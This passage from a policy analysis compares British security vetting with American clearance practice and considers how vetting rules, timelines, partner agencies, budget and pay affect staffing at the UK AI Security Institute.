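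If UKSV still works to the 95-day target and meets it, DV is probably faster than an American Top Secret clearance, which is projected to take 146 days on average. The two periods may not start and end at the same points, though. Some cases can also be late even when UKSV meets the target. If AISI recruited five people for DV posts, and each had a 15% chance of missing the deadline, there would be a 56% chance that at least one did. Departments can ask UKSV to prioritise up to 3% of their requests, so a department that submitted 200 a year could ask for priority on six.

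### Drugs, foreign ties and refusals

The Cabinet Office policy sets out broad considerations for British officials, such as dishonesty, debt, irresponsible behaviour, conflicts of interest and vulnerability to pressure. They have no equivalent of SEAD 4's thirteen guidelines. When judging conduct, they consider how serious and frequent it was, why it happened, whether someone could exploit it, and how open the applicant has been.

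Past drug use falls under these general considerations. DV officers ask about alcohol and substance use in the interview. Officials doing a CTC do not usually investigate behaviour, but can consider drug use if they learn of it. The policy's main criteria set no period of abstinence and contain no ban like the Bond Amendment. An official may therefore have more freedom to overlook a few uses of cannabis, but can also refuse someone whom another official would approve. A researcher who last took MDMA eighteen months ago can compare their case with dozens of published American decisions, but Britain has no similar body of published cases.

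The policy is equally general about foreign ties. Depending on the level, officials may check police and MI5 records for an applicant's partner, recent former partners, parents and partner's parents. They look for links to espionage, terrorism or weapons proliferation, and for anything a foreign state could use to put pressure on the applicant. If a naturalised researcher's parents live in Shanghai, a clean result from MI5 would show little, because British agencies may know nothing about the parents. Under the policy, officials must not let cultural bias affect their judgement. Outsiders cannot tell whether these officials are more lenient than American judges towards people with Chinese relatives.

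Officials can also grant a clearance with restrictions, or with an extra review of only the areas of concern after about 18 months to two years. This could suit a cyber researcher with family in another country, if AISI could keep her away from work concerning that country.

Outside applicants have fewer rights in Britain than in the United States. An employee of an American contractor can get a statement of reasons and a hearing. A job applicant refused clearance in Britain cannot appeal the vetting decision and may never learn the reason, but can bring a discrimination claim or seek judicial review. Existing staff can appeal internally and then to an independent panel, which can only make recommendations.

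The department that needs the clearance makes the final decision, and until recently it could overrule UKSV. Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog* reports that the Foreign Office did so for Lord Mandelson, the government's choice for ambassador to Washington, granting him DV clearance against UKSV's recommendation. After this became public, the government suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule UKSV, with effect from 17 April 2026. It then extended the suspension to every department (Beyond the Vote, 2026). The suspension lasts until Sir Adrian Fulford completes his vetting review, whose terms of reference appeared in June (*Vetting Review Terms of Reference*, 2026). For now, AISI's department cannot clear anyone UKSV has advised against, even a biologist with scarce expertise.

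### Classified expertise elsewhere in government

AISI can work with cleared specialists without employing them all. On its careers page, it promises staff the chance to work with national security experts. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body. AISI would also set up a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. It is unclear how many staff these bodies lend AISI, or how quickly.

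For cyber work, the government also has the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that includes AISI, universities and GCHQ, the government's signals intelligence agency. The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, runs an Offensive Security Unit within the laboratory. The Alan Turing Institute requires eligibility for DV for one of its posts, and it asks applicants for their current nationality, nationality at birth and any others they hold. Moving a test from AISI to a partner like this can bring in more cleared people, but there is still a shortage of AI researchers who can get DV.

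A test involving British nuclear secrets would depend on the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs the country's warheads. Even the police officers posted there need DV, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*. AISI's foreign engineers could help only with the unclassified part of the test.

Borrowing someone who already has DV should be faster than vetting a new recruit. British policy allows departments to transfer clearances, but the receiving department decides whether to accept one. The 2018 policy has no equivalent of the American five-day deadline. Departments that work together every week can probably arrange a transfer quickly, but an unusual secondment could take much longer.

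### Size, money and pay

AISI is much larger than CAISSI. It grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISSI's, which works out at roughly $80 million (about £60 million) a year. It is unclear how many of its staff came from abroad.

AISI also has unusual freedom over pay. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service base salary, and in 2025 it advertised technical packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. By comparison, the Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a 12-month post in AI and cyber security that required eligibility for SC, though the jobs may differ in seniority. Leading AI companies in London can still pay far more than either.

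Britain lets foreigners work at AISI, which must have helped the institute grow but does not by itself explain its growth. This openness is mainly a hiring rule, and it matters because so many AISI posts need little or no vetting. AISI's early growth is unlikely to have depended on fast clearances, because it began recruiting in 2023, while UKSV was still recovering from its worst year.

Money seems to matter more than citizenship rules. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AISI had 100 technical staff and 40 were foreigners. A citizenship rule like CAISSI's would have excluded at most those 40, and AISI could have replaced some of them with Britons. With CAISSI's budget and the same spending per person, AISI could have employed only about a dozen technical staff of any nationality.
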